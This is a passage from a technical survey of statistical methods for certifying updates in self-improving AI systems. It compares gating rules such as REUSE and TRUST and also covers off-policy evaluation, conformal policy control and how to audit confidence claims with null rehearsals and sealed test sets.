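Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on Covertype, a dataset for predicting the type of forest on a piece of land from measurements such as elevation and soil type. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) proposed up to eight changes to a conventional classifier. Each method had 30 runs with an evaluation set of 2,000 examples and 30 with 10,000. The researchers counted an acceptance as false if the new version did no better than the old one on 50,000 separate examples. The optimism gap is the final improvement measured on the evaluation set minus the improvement on those separate examples. Gains and gaps are in percentage points:

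| Rule | False acceptances, n = 2,000 | Gain | Gap | False acceptances, n = 10,000 | Gain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the highest score | 75 of 390 | 7.04 | 0.43 | 71 of 426 | 7.19 | 0.15 |
| Elite | 89 of 429 | 6.72 | 0.47 | 59 of 410 | 6.85 | 0.16 |
| DGM-style | 34 of 193 | 3.89 | 0.06 | 18 of 217 | 4.03 | 0.01 |
| PACE-style | 4 of 193 | 6.45 | 0.31 | 3 of 243 | 7.23 | 0.10 |
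| Bonferroni-style | 0 of 38 | 2.35 | 0.21 | 0 of 194 | 6.90 | 0.10 |
| REUSE | 0 of 97 | 7.02 | 0.05 | 0 of 177 | 7.19 | 0.06 |

"Elite" builds on one of the four best versions so far, and "DGM-style" imitates how the Darwin Gödel Machine, a self-improving coding agent, chooses which version to modify. Sun and colleagues implemented all the competing rules themselves, so these results do not directly test the original systems. For example, their PACE-style rule tests all eight candidates at a level of 0.05 on a fixed sample, whereas PACE uses an e-process.

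At n = 2,000, keeping the classifier with the highest score led to at least one false acceptance in each of the 30 runs, but the final gain on this task was as large as with REUSE. The false acceptances did little lasting damage because even the worst one lowered accuracy by only 0.89 points and later updates made up for it. Unlike the simple rule, REUSE gave a statistical guarantee for each accepted update.

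It also gave lower bounds on the total improvement. At n = 2,000, the bounds for the individual updates added up to 0.92 points on average, while the measured gain was 7.02 points. Comparing the final version directly with the starting version gave a higher bound of 3.10 points, because this requires only one margin instead of one for each update. At n = 10,000, the direct bound was 5.33 points. The direct bound has its own error level of 0.05, so a claim that combines it with the guarantee for the updates holds with 90% confidence.

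None of the 30 runs produced a false acceptance, which is consistent with the theorem but is modest evidence on its own. At 95% confidence, the failure rate could still be as high as 9.5% per run.

### Why REUSE accepted more updates than the Bonferroni rule

The Bonferroni-style rule tests every candidate at 0.05/1,600, or 0.000031, because 200 rounds with eight candidates make 1,600 comparisons. If K = 8 and t is the round number in the REUSE formula, the level after the first acceptance is at most 0.000022. With this stricter level, REUSE should have accepted fewer updates, but at n = 2,000 it accepted 97 in total, compared with 38 for the Bonferroni-style rule.

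Sun and colleagues don't discuss this discrepancy, but their appendix has enough detail to explain it. In the main experiment, only REUSE had its proposer work on a draft using 20,000 separate development examples. The proposer submitted the draft to the evaluation set once it looked clearly better on the development examples. This changed the tests in two ways.

Submitting a single draft means that K is 1, and t counts only the rounds that use the evaluation set. In ten further runs with the same settings, REUSE averaged only 4.3 tests on the evaluation set per run. If the first four drafts all pass, the levels for the sign tests are 0.0063, 0.00069, 0.00017 and 0.00006. None of the first four levels is below 0.000035, whatever the earlier decisions. REUSE was therefore less strict than the Bonferroni-style rule for most of a typical run.

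A draft could also combine several small changes before it was tested, and larger improvements are easier to detect. Accepted updates under REUSE raised accuracy by 2.2 points on average, compared with 0.5 points under the rule that keeps the highest score.

The whole advantage seems to come from the screening. A variant without drafts, which tested the candidate with the best development score in every round, accepted 1.0 updates per run at n = 2,000 and 3.3 at n = 10,000, compared with 1.3 and 6.5 for the Bonferroni-style rule. The Bonferroni-style rule might have done much better with the same drafts, but the experiments didn't include that combination.

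The drafts seem to have changed the search as well. Four REUSE runs at n = 2,000 gained 9.7 to 10.8 points, while no run of any competing method gained more than 7.44. Without those four runs, REUSE's average gain would be about 6.5 points instead of 7.02. The table therefore compares complete systems, and the differences in gain can't be attributed to the acceptance rule alone.

A separate experiment with ten runs isolates the effect of the test. Sun and colleagues cut the development set to 500 examples and relaxed the screening so that more poor drafts would reach the test. With an evaluation set of 10,000 examples, REUSE rejected all nine drafts that were no improvement and made no false acceptances among 47. When they accepted every submitted draft without a test, six acceptances were false, across five of the ten runs. The final gains were again similar with and without the test.

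### TRUST and the tolerated loss

Gao and colleagues consider run-level control too strict for small evaluation sets, so they instead limit the proportion of accepted updates that are harmful. Their false evolution rate is a false discovery rate in which an accepted update counts as false only if it lowers performance by a tolerance ε or more. In their main experiments, they limited this rate to 30% and set ε to 10 percentage points, so an accepted update that lowered performance by 9 points didn't count as false.

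TRUST draws tasks at random from a fixed pool and bets against the hypothesis that the candidate loses at least ε. The wealth required to accept an update depends on the remaining error budget and falls as more updates are accepted. If the budget is split equally over 30 rounds, the required wealth is 100 before the first acceptance and 50 after it. A language model can shift more of the budget to promising candidates. The guarantee holds even if the model judges badly, because it has to decide before the test begins.

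The rule for spending the budget comes from e-LORD, which requires each bet to be fair given everything that happened before. Reused tasks can break this condition, so TRUST makes the bet harder to win. It converts the difference D between the two scores into Y = (1 + D)/2. A candidate that loses at least 10 points has an expected Y of at most 0.45 on new tasks. TRUST raises this break-even value to

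0.45 + ζβ,

where ζ is the probability that the next task has appeared in an earlier test, and β is a correction that the developers choose.

The experiments used β = 0.01. If every task has been used before, the break-even value is 0.46, which corresponds to a loss of 8 points instead of 10. The guarantee therefore depends on the assumption that a candidate with a true loss of 10 points or more still has an expected loss of at least 8 points on reused tasks. If this assumption is false, the limit on the false evolution rate may not hold.

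Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on what the proposer sees. Gao and colleagues allow feedback such as failed tasks or summaries of common errors. Suppose a pool has 200 tasks, and a new prompt contains the answers to 30 that the incumbent failed. If the prompt also makes the agent fail 12% of tasks it used to solve, the candidate will score about 3 points higher on the pool but about 12 points lower on new tasks. A correction of 2 points is far too small here. Larger values of β would correct for more overfitting but reject more good updates, and Gao and colleagues say they have no method for finding the right value from data.

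### What the TRUST experiments show

Gao and colleagues tested agents on HotpotQA and DROP, two sets of reading-comprehension questions, and on APPS, a set of programming problems. They used two language models, with 200 validation tasks and 300 test tasks for each benchmark. Every combination had five runs of 30 rounds. Averaged over the six combinations, the results were:

| Gate | Gain in points | Accepted updates that were not improvements | Improving candidates accepted |
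|---|---|---|---|
| Keep any higher score | 23.6 | 45.59% | 51% |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.11% | 8% |
| Run-level control with Hoeffding's bound | 2.8 | 0% | 0.6% |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.78% | 14% |

The rate that fell from 45.59% to 2.78% counts every accepted update that failed to improve the score. The guarantee is less strict and allows up to 30% of accepted updates to lose 10 points or more, so it doesn't explain a rate as low as 2.78%.

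The small number of tasks is a more likely explanation. A pass/fail candidate that wins on 10% of tasks, loses on 10% and ties on the rest is no improvement, but its loss is well within the tolerance, so TRUST is allowed to accept it. If all the tasks have been used before, reaching a wealth of 100 would typically take about 300 of them, even with the best fixed stake. The pool has only 200, so a neutral change usually has to be lucky to pass.

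PACE had an even lower rate of non-improving acceptances than TRUST, although its gain was 2.4 points smaller. Much of the drop from 45.59% therefore does not require correcting for reuse. The rates are also based on few acceptances. Only two of the 30 TRUST runs had any non-improving acceptances, and with 300 test tasks it is hard to tell whether a small change was an improvement.

One experiment varied the correction, β, on HotpotQA with one of the models. The share of accepted updates that brought no improvement was 23% with β = 0, 10% with β = 0.01 and 0% with β = 0.03. This suggests that a higher threshold filters out more bad updates, but it doesn't show how much, if at all, reuse inflated scores, because raising the threshold would probably have a similar effect with new tasks.

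### Choosing between the procedures

| | Recycled budget | REUSE | TRUST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | With probability at least 1 − δ, the run approves no unacceptable update | With probability at least 1 − δ, every accepted update improves on the incumbent | The expected share of accepted updates that lose ε or more is within a chosen limit |
| Feedback from the evaluation set | Accept or reject | Accept or reject | Scores and failed tasks allowed |
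| Main assumption | Independent evaluation set, no other feedback | Independent evaluation set, no other feedback | Reuse inflates scores by no more than β allows |
| Evaluation set in the experiments | 100 to 800 | 2,000 or 10,000 | 200 |

The test statistics used by Feng and colleagues also rely on a normal approximation, whereas the sign test in REUSE is exact. Recycling itself needs only valid p-values, so developers could combine it with the sign test, though neither paper tries this. The difference in how the two methods divide the budget can be large. The table gives the level of the next test for δ = 0.05 and one candidate at a time. The recycling column uses the 80% rule for the initial budget as well, and the REUSE column includes the half that it reserves for the lower bound:

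| Results so far | Recycling | REUSE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.040 | 0.013 |
| 1 acceptance | 0.032 | 0.0014 |
| 4 acceptances in a row | 0.016 | 0.000056 |
| 1 rejection | 0.0080 | 0.0042 |
| 10 rejections in a row | 0.000000004 | 0.00019 |

Recycling with these shares is much better for a team that tests rarely and expects most updates to pass. The REUSE schedule is better for an automated search with many failures, because the 80% rule leaves almost no significance level for later tests after a long run of rejections. A more even division would make recycling less sensitive to rejections but would lower the level of the first tests.

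With recycling or REUSE, a team can study failures only on separate development tasks, as the proposer did in the Covertype experiment. TRUST does not require this separation, but its guarantee then depends on how well β is chosen.

With only a few hundred tasks, run-level control can detect only large improvements. For REUSE, Sun and colleagues give the smallest improvement that the test can reliably detect as approximately

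√( 2d · ln(2/δ_{t,p}) / n ),

where d is the proportion of tasks on which the two versions differ. With 200 tasks, d = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, this is about 10 percentage points for the very first test. With 2,000 tasks it is about 3 points.

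## Testing new policies on data from old ones

Most of the tests described so far run each candidate on the evaluation tasks, which isn't always possible. A hospital can't treat last year's patients again under a new dosing rule, and trying the rule on new patients may harm them. Off-policy evaluation instead estimates a policy's performance from episodes that earlier policies generated. A search for high estimates can end up with policies very unlike the earlier ones, and the estimates are least reliable for such policies.

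### Importance weighting

Suppose a system chooses between actions A and B in each episode. A succeeds 85% of the time and B 95%, but the developers don't know this. The old policy chose A in 80% of episodes and B in 20%. The new policy would choose A in 20% and B in 80%. B is too rare in the recorded episodes, so each episode with B has to count for more. Importance weighting multiplies every score by

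w = (new policy's probability of the recorded action) / (old policy's probability of it),

which is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for A and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for B. The average weighted score has an expected value of

0.8 · 0.25 · 0.85 + 0.2 · 4 · 0.95 = 0.93.

The old probabilities cancel out, leaving the new policy's true success rate. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any policy chosen without looking at the recorded episodes, provided the old policy sometimes took every action the new one might take. If the old policy never took B, the estimate leaves out B's successes and is too low on average. Thomas and colleagues show that their lower bound remains valid in that case. An estimate of harm would also be too low on average, because it leaves out the harm B would do, and this makes the new policy look safer than it is.

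The table shows how quickly the noise grows as the policies move apart. The new policy always takes B in 80% of episodes, and only the old policy changes. The last column gives the number of episodes that would provide an equally precise estimate if the developers ran the new policy itself:

| Old policy's share of B | Weight on B | Standard error, 1,000 recorded episodes | Equivalent new episodes |
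|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | 0.8 points | 1,000 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 2.0 points | 155 |
| 20% | 4 | 4.7 points | 29 |
| 5% | 16 | 10.6 points | 6 |
| 1% | 80 | 24.5 points | 1 |

In an episode with several steps, the ratios for each step are multiplied to give the episode's weight, so a ratio of 3 at each of 20 steps gives a weight of about 3.5 billion. On a 20-step version of Mountain Car, Thomas and colleagues calculated that a weighted return could exceed a billion, although the largest in 100,000 episodes was about 316 and the average was 0.191. Hoeffding's inequality, which depends on the largest possible value, gave a lower bound of about −5.8 million for a return that can't be negative. Their own bound, which truncates large values, gave 0.154.

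### How a search exploits the weights

Suppose each episode starts in a recognisable situation, such as a patient with a particular medical history, and two actions, A and B, each succeed half the time in every situation. Every policy then has an expected success rate of 50%. The old policy took A in 900 of 1,000 episodes and B in the other 100, and each action succeeded in exactly half of its episodes.

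A policy that always takes A gets a weight of 10/9 on each of the 450 successes with A, so its estimate is a correct 50%. If a search then switches the policy to B in only the 50 situations where the old policy tried B and succeeded, each of those successes gets a weight of 10, which adds 500/1,000 to the estimate and raises it to 100%. The usual 95% lower bound based on the standard error is 89%. Even Hoeffding's bound, with the range widened to 10, is 61%.

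One common check is whether the weights average about 1, as they should for a policy chosen in advance. Here they average 1.5, and dividing the estimate by that average lowers it to 67%, which is still too high. A more thorough search can find a policy that passes the check. If the policy repeats every recorded action that succeeded and switches to the other action wherever the recorded one failed, the weights average exactly 1 and the estimate is 100%.

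### Adaptive collection and adaptive dependence

Old data can also mislead if the policy that collected them kept changing in response to earlier results. This problem, called adaptive collection, is easy to confuse with adaptive dependence, where the developers used the test data to choose the policy under test, but a dataset can have either problem without the other.

Adaptive collection can bias an average. For example, a system tries B once and tries it again only if the first attempt succeeded. If B succeeds half the time, its average score is 0 with probability 1/2, 0.5 with probability 1/4 and 1 with probability 1/4. The expected average is 0.375, below B's true success rate of 0.5, because the system stops after an initial failure and never collects a later success that could raise the average.

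Importance weighting corrects for this if the system always keeps some chance of choosing B and records that chance. For example, the system might choose B the second time with probability 0.9 after a success and 0.1 after a failure. To evaluate a policy that always takes B, the developers weight a second attempt with B by 1/0.9 after a success and by 1/0.1, or 10, after a failure. The expected weighted score is 0.5 in both cases.

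The same reasoning extends the bet behind an e-process to old data. For a fixed policy π and a bar b, the wealth becomes

E_n = E_{n−1} · (1 + λ_n (w_n R_n − b)), with 0 ≤ λ_n ≤ 1/b,

where R_n is the score in episode n. Given everything that happened before episode n, the expected value of w_n R_n is J(π), regardless of which policy collected the episode or why the developers were using it. If J(π) is at most b, the bet is therefore never favourable, and Ville's inequality applies. Running one bet for every possible b gives an off-policy confidence sequence. The tester doesn't need to know the largest possible weight, because a large weight can only increase the wealth.

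The noise from the weights still means the test needs many more episodes. In the first example, the new policy has a true success rate of 93%. With the best fixed stake, testing it against a 90% bar at δ = 0.05 would take about 540 episodes if the developers could run the new policy, but about 14,500 if they could use only episodes recorded under the old one.

An off-policy confidence sequence solves only the problem of adaptive collection, so developers must still fix π before the first episode in the bet. In the example where the estimate rose to 100%, a single unchanging policy had collected all the data, so the error came entirely from adaptive dependence. As with other tests, developers can divide δ among a list of policies fixed in advance, or freeze the chosen policy and bet only on later episodes, which any other policy may collect.

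### The bias of learned outcome models

Importance weighting works badly when there are many possible actions, and it can't be used if the old policy's probabilities are unknown. In these cases, researchers often train a model to predict the outcome of every action, then average its predictions for the actions the new policy would take. If the same model also guided the search for that policy, the search will favor policies whose outcomes the model overestimates. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that the evaluation can still fail badly when a second model, trained on separate data, is used to evaluate the policy.

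Write e(x, a) for the evaluation model's error in situation x, its prediction for action a minus the true expected outcome. Then

expected estimate = J(π̂) + average of e(x, a) over the situations and actions that π̂ produces.

Fitting the two models to separate data makes their random errors independent. But models with the same structure can still make the same systematic errors, and the search favours actions that both models overrate.

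Bastani and colleagues construct a case with a treatment dose between 0 and 1. The benefit rises in a straight line to 1 at a dose of 0.99, then drops to 0 at a dose of 1. The historical doses are uniformly random, and the model is a straight line through the origin. With unlimited data, its slope is 0.995. The model therefore recommends a dose of 1 and predicts a benefit of 0.995, but the true benefit is 0.

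The model looks good by the usual standards. Its typical error on the historical doses is only about 0.06, and a second model trained on separate data would produce the same line. More data would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong number. A richer model may not help either. In another example from Bastani and colleagues, the model could represent the truth exactly, but regularisation, which pulls uncertain estimates towards zero, creates a similar bias.

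Bastani and colleagues also simulated assigning refugees to cities, in an environment where no policy could improve on random assignment. Evaluation with an outcome model still showed employment gains of about 60%. Published studies of real programmes had found gains of 22–75% using similar methods. Those programmes may still have had an effect. After Bastani and colleagues shared their critique, one of the research teams established gains using estimates that don't depend on an outcome model.

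A survey found 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that estimated a model, used it to optimise a decision and reported the improvement. Of these, 53 relied on a model to evaluate the resulting policy, and 35 used the same model that had chosen it.

If the old policy's probabilities are known, importance weighting can correct the model's estimate. The corrected estimate is the model's average prediction plus the average weighted difference between recorded and predicted outcomes. If the model overrates B by ten points, the recorded outcomes for B average ten points below its predictions, and the correction removes the error. The corrected estimate is unbiased however bad the model is, as long as the developers chose the new policy using other data. A better model makes the estimate less noisy.

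### Conformal Policy Control

Developers can use the old data to decide how far a new policy may depart from the old one, instead of searching without limits and then checking the result. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach, starting from a safe reference policy π₀ whose expected loss must be at most a tolerance α. If the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, the 90% bar corresponds to α = 0.1. The developers split the data in two, using the training part to produce an optimised policy π₁ and keeping the other part for calibration.

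The method then mixes the two policies by limiting how much more likely each action may become:

π_β(a) is proportional to min( π₁(a), β · π₀(a) ).

In the two-action example, the safe policy takes B in 20% of episodes and the optimised policy in 80%. With β = 0.25 the result is the safe policy. The share of B is 50% with β = 1 and 67% with β = 2, and β = 4 gives the optimised policy. To find the right β, the method goes through these steps:

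1. Start with the smallest β, which gives the safe policy.
2. Reweight the calibration losses to estimate the loss under π_β. Add one imaginary episode with the worst possible loss and the largest possible weight.
3. If the estimate is at most α, try a larger β. Otherwise, stop and use the last β that passed.

Suppose the calibration set has 100 episodes, A failed in 4 of 80 and B failed in 4 of 20. The tolerance is 15%. A policy that takes B with probability p has weighted failures of 5 + 15p, and the imaginary episode has a weight of 5p, so the condition is

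(5 + 15p + 5p) / (100 + 5p) ≤ 0.15.

The policy may therefore take B in up to 52% of episodes, with β at about 1.08. Without the imaginary episode, the limit would be 67%.

The calibration data both choose β and justify the choice, so the guarantee has to allow for selection. It does this through the stability of the procedure:

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) · ε.

Here B is the largest possible loss, and ε is an upper bound on the average relative change in β when one calibration episode replaces another. With B = 1, α = 0.15 and ε = 0.05, the expected loss is at most about 19%. The guarantee is close to the stated tolerance only if no single episode has much influence on β.

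The theorem also covers repeated updates, with calibration data from several earlier policies, but only if the weights are exact. Computing exact weights requires considering every possible order of the recorded episodes, which quickly becomes impossible as the number of episodes grows. In practice, Prinster and colleagues treat the earlier policies as one mixture and estimate the largest weight from samples, but the theorem doesn't cover these approximations.

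Policy control was tested on two main tasks. In one, an algorithm chose which records to add to the training sets of three regression models, where some records were infeasible. Policy control kept the share of infeasible choices within the 20% tolerance, and in some cases the resulting model predicted better than one trained without the limit. In the other, a language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences for an artificial problem that resembles protein design. Without control, the share of infeasible proposals soon rose above 80%. Tolerances above 60% slightly improved the best result, probably because fewer evaluations went to infeasible sequences.

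A related method for setting thresholds removed doubtful claims from GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to medical questions. It kept the average share of false claims within the target and retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives did. In the two policy tasks, though, a violation only wasted a choice or an evaluation, so those tasks are weak evidence about settings where failures are rare and serious.

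### From expected loss to high probability

A limit on expected loss is weaker than the confidence bounds used elsewhere in this subject, because it also averages over the calibration data. If the limit α is 10%, a method may choose a policy with a 5% risk for half of all possible calibration sets and one with a 15% risk for the other half. The average risk is 10%, which meets the limit, but half the time the developers deploy a policwhose risk exceeds it.

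Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, aim for

P( risk of the deployed policy > α ) ≤ δ

in every round. They deal separately with estimating risk from adaptively collected data and with choosing a policy based on those estimates.

To estimate a candidate policy's risk, Conformal Policy Control builds a table with a row for each past policy and the candidate, and a column for each episode. Each cell contains the probability that the row's policy gives the action recorded in that episode. The table also has a column for an imaginary next episode, which is assigned the worst possible loss. The method then rescales the rows and columns in turn until each adds up to 1, and uses the candidate's row as the weights for estimating its risk. These weights approximate the ones the method needs in theory, and in the experiments they produced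 less noisy estimates than ordinary importance weighting.

The developers start with a finite list of candidate policies, such as versions of one policy with more or less randomness. They multiply each episode's contribution to the estimation error by a random number and record the largest simulated underestimate of risk across the list. They repeat this many times and set a margin q that the largest underestimate exceeds in only a fraction δ of the simulations. A candidate is eligible if its estimated risk plus q is at most α. Because q covers the whole list at once, as in Cho and colleagues' test of several treatment cutoffs, the developers may deploy any eligible candidate. If there are none, they use a safe fallback.

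The new guarantee covers the policy the developers actually deploy, but its probability approaches 1 − δ only as the data grow. Conformal Policy Control's weaker guarantee holds for finite samples, at least with exact weights. The new guarantee also applies to each round separately, not to the whole run.

The theorem treats each round's list of candidates as fixed and assumes that the policies collecting the data meet certain stability conditions. But in two of the experiments, each deployed policy collected new data for both training and calibration, so calibration results could still influence the candidates in later rounds in the same way as in Daedalus2.

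The benefit of the extension is clearest in the medical question-answering task, where Guo and colleagues compared the methods on 1,000 random splits of the data with δ = 0.2. The selection rule from Conformal Policy Control kept the share of false claims within the target on average, but not reliably on individual splits. The new method did both, and it was less cautious than an existing method that uses concentration inequalities. This task has no policy updates, so it tests only the correction for selection. In simulations of breast-cancer diagnosis and stock investment, which used adaptively collected data, the new method also met its targets across 500 runs.

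### Updates that change the conditions of the test

The methods above assume that a new policy will face the same kinds of situation as the old one. An update can change them, for example if users give harder tasks to an agent that has improved. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, adds a correction for this to a test of changes to an agent's prompts and settings. The candidate and the incumbent attempt the same tasks, and the test accepts the candidate if

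lower bound on the average gain − ε · W₁ ≥ −tolerance.

W₁ measures how far apart the two sets of scores are. To calculate it, the tester sorts both sets and averages the absolute differences between scores of the same rank. The factor ε describes how strongly changing the policy alters the conditions. For pass/fail tasks, W₁ is the difference between the two success rates. With ε = 0.5, a gain of six percentage points therefore leads to a deduction of three.

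Because both versions attempt the same tasks, W₁ can't detect whether users will later bring different tasks. The deduction is large enough only if the developers choose a high enough ε. Sengupta acknowledges that the correction depends on knowing a limit for ε, and leaves open whether the error control still holds when an agent proposes its own updates. The live experiments, on 52 software-engineering tasks, left out this test to save time, so the four or five additional tasks that the full system solved are not evidence for it.

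Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026) prove a guarantee for a more limited problem in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*. A safety filter checks each action a robot's controller proposes and changes it if the robot would get too close to an obstacle. Because its model of the robot is imperfect, the filter adds a safety margin. A smaller margin lets the robot move more freely, but it also changes the robot's movements and therefore the prediction errors the margin has to cover.

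The robot starts with a large margin known to be safe. For each smaller margin on a fixed list, a bet tests the hypothesis that the error exceeds that margin with probability at least α at every step. With α = 0.1 and a stake of 0.5, the wealth grows by 5% after each step where the error stays within the margin and falls by 45% after each step where it doesn't. Growing from 1 to 20 takes at least 62 steps.

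Because conditions change during the test, a wealth of 20 is evidence only that the risk was below α at some point since the test began. The filter therefore needs an upper bound on how much the risk could have increased since then. This bound depends on how much the robot's position, speed and control inputs have changed, and how much the random disturbances may have changed. The filter uses the margin only if α plus this bound is at most a higher tolerance α₀.

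Old certificates become less useful as conditions change, so new tests start at regular intervals while unfinished ones continue. The r-th test gets an error level of

δ_r = δ / ( κ · (r + 1) · ln²(r + 1) ), with κ ≈ 2.11,

and these levels add up to δ over an unlimited number of tests. They fall more slowly than those of the spending series δ/(r(r+1)):

| Test | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
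| Safety-filter schedule | δ/2.03 | δ/133 | δ/4,540 | δ/101,000 |
| δ/(r(r+1)) | δ/2 | δ/110 | δ/10,100 | δ/1,001,000 |

All margins on the list can share the same δ_r. An error that exceeds a large margin also exceeds every smaller one, so the evidence that a larger margin is adequate is always at least as strong. If any inadequate margin passes by mistake, the largest inadequate one must have passed too, so limiting the probability of that one event is enough. The tests may use overlapping data, since the union bound still applies. The researchers fixed the list of margins before the run, so adaptive dependence isn't a problem.

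Trakas and colleagues simulated a robot in a maze with a risk limit of α₀ = 0.30, using 200 runs for each version of the method. The risk never exceeded the limit, which at 95% confidence means it would do so in at most 1.5% of runs. With two existing methods, the risk exceeded the limit at least once in 65.5% and 99.5% of runs, but those methods are designed to control only the average frequency of errors.

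The benefit depended on how tightly the filter could bound the increase in risk. With δ = 0.20 and α = 0.25, a loose bound left the average margin at 97% of the safe starting value and saved no time. The tightest bound reduced the margin to 52% and shortened the average run from 54.4 to 51.3 seconds. In the simulation, the researchers could give the filter a correct bound on changes in the disturbances. On a real robot, that bound would have to come from prior knowledge or further data, and the guarantee no longer applies if the bound is too low.

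The guarantee also limits the risk at each step, not over a whole journey. For a journey, Trakas and colleagues bound the probability of leaving the safe region by

δ + 1 − (1 − α₀)^m,

where m is the number of steps after the earliest possible certificate. With δ = 0.20 and α₀ = 0.30, this exceeds 1 after only five steps.

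## Checking and reporting a confidence claim

A buyer who is told that "the final policy meets the bar with 95% confidence" needs to know the history of the training run as well as the score. The same score can support a valid bound or a worthless one, depending on how the developers arrived at it.

### Facts to ask for

1. How many versions did the developers test? The count should include rejected versions, side branches and settings that someone tried briefly and abandoned.
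2. Which test results reached the learner or its developers? A yes or no, a score and a list of failed tasks need very different corrections, and a remark in a meeting counts as feedback too.
3. Did the team restart or drop any runs? If each of five independent runs has a 5% chance of a false acceptance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^5, or 23%, and the team may report only that run.
4. How did the team choose the checkpoint, the saved version that it reports? The winner's curse inflates the score of the best checkpoint on the test set, but not that of a checkpoint named in advance.
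5. What counts as an independent observation: an episode, a task or a whole training run?

Published work often leaves these questions open. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) examined 90 studies of AI systems that their developers describe as recursively self-improving. They recorded that 60% of the studies evaluated the system on tasks that played no part in selection. Fourteen studies used their evaluation tasks for selection, and eight did not state how the tasks related to training. The 60% is probably too high, because an AI assistant did most of the classification and the share was only 45% in the random sample that people checked.

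The choice of unit of observation can change a confidence limit a great deal. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) took code changes by AI agents that a benchmark had accepted and graded them again without network access. Removing network access changed the test conditions for only 59 of these changes, and all 59 passed again. If the 59 results are independent, the 95% upper limit on the rejection rate is 4.95%. But the changes came from only 25 tasks, and if only the tasks are independent, the limit on the share of tasks with a rejection is 11.3%. The researchers excluded another 13 changes of the same kind because they couldn't evaluate them properly. Counting those as rejections raises the limit for individual changes to 27%.

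In the running example, the 1,000 episodes might be ten attempts at each of 100 tasks. If the policy either always solves a task or always fails it, there are only 100 independent results. The exact pass mark for a 90% bar is then 96 of the 100 tasks, compared with 91.6% for 1,000 independent episodes.

A claim about the training method needs several training runs, because a thousand episodes with one policy are still a single observation of the method that produced it. Of the 90 studies, 66 reported only one run or did not give the number of runs.

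### A rehearsal with worthless updates

If developers claim that a whole run is free of false acceptances, they can test the claim under the null hypothesis. They run the complete pipeline with updates they know to be worthless, keep the feedback and stopping rules the same, and record whether the pipeline accepts anything, since any acceptance would be false.

The worthless updates must still change individual results. Adding a comment to the code leaves every score the same, so a pipeline that requires a higher score never accepts it, and the rehearsal finds no false acceptances even if the pipeline is flawed. For yes/no tasks, developers can replace the answer key with coin tosses. Every policy then has a true success rate of 50%, whatever the proposer does, and the pipeline can test candidates against a 50% threshold. Tossing the coins again creates a new evaluation set without new tasks.

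Shuffling the feedback is another option, but it breaks the link between the evaluation set and the proposer, so it measures the effects of selection and repetition but not adaptive dependence. With a random answer key, the proposer still receives real feedback about the evaluation set and can overfit to it. However, a language model may behave differently when the correct answers make no sense, so even this rehearsal is only an approximation.

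Chen and colleagues calculate what happens if a pipeline keeps any version with a higher score. Suppose it tests an initial version and 99 worthless proposals with independent noise. The i-th score is the highest so far with probability 1/i, so the pipeline accepts on average

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

proposals. The winner's curse raises the reported success rate while the true rate stays the same. A rehearsal is clean only if the initial version happens to score highest, which has a probability of 1%. Even one or two rehearsals would almost certainly expose this rule.

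Showing that a good rule works takes many more. If the run-level error rate is q, all of m independent rehearsals are clean with probability (1 − q)^m. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper limit

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/m).

The second row below gives the corresponding limit when one rehearsal has a false acceptance:

| Rehearsals | 10 | 20 | 59 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None with a false acceptance | 25.9% | 13.9% | 4.95% | 3.0% |
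| One with a false acceptance | 39.4% | 21.6% | 7.8% | 4.7% |

Twenty rehearsals with no false acceptances are compatible with a run-level error rate of almost 14%. Bringing the upper confidence limit on that rate below 5% takes 59 rehearsals if none has a false acceptance, and 93 if one does.

Each rehearsal needs its own draw of evaluation data, because 59 rehearsals on one fixed set would only show how the pipeline behaves on that set. The team should also fix the number of rehearsals in advance. If it adjusts the pipeline after each failure and restarts the count, it may eventually get 59 clean rehearsals by luck. A pipeline that rejects everything would always look clean, so the team should plant a real improvement in some runs and check that the pipeline accepts it.

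Chen and colleagues found some kind of null control in 17 of the 90 studies, though their checks suggest they may have missed some.

### The sealed final test

A sealed test set consists of episodes that neither the learner nor the developers see until every choice is final. The team uses it once:

1. Draw the episodes at random and store them where the learner and developers can't read them.
2. Freeze the policy, the scoring program, the number of episodes, the error level and the rules for crashes and cheating.
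3. Run the policy on all the episodes.
4. Report the result, whatever it is.

Because the policy is independent of the sealed episodes, the ordinary bound for a single policy is valid, and the pass mark is 916 out of 1,000. Dropped runs and the choice of checkpoint no longer affect this bound, but they still matter for claims about the training method.

Rules for awkward cases need to be set before the test, when nobody knows whom they will favour. Ding and colleagues committed their protocol and code to a repository before collecting the main data. In a follow-up experiment, their rules required every run of a reference solution to pass. When one failed, they reported the experiment as inconclusive instead of dropping the task or repeating the run.

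Even a good policy can fail the sealed test by chance. A team that wants a second attempt can seal two sets of 1,000 episodes in advance and use an error level of 0.025 for each, which raises the pass mark to 919.

Small sealed sets provide little evidence. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a 2026 paper on guardrails for self-improving agents, the largest test suite had 81 training cases and 19 held-out cases. The pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the training cases and 10.5 on the held-out ones, which the paper presents as evidence of generalisation. But 10.5 points is two cases out of 19. Even if the new version fixed two cases and broke none, a paired sign test would give a p-value of 0.25. The other suites had only four to eight held-out cases, and the paper acknowledges that these can reveal little beyond gross failure.

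### Comparing the reused and sealed scores

Suppose the chosen version succeeded in 943 of the 1,000 reused episodes and 931 of the 1,000 sealed ones. The gap is 1.2 percentage points, and its approximate standard error is

√( 0.937 × 0.063 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000) ) ≈ 1.1 points.

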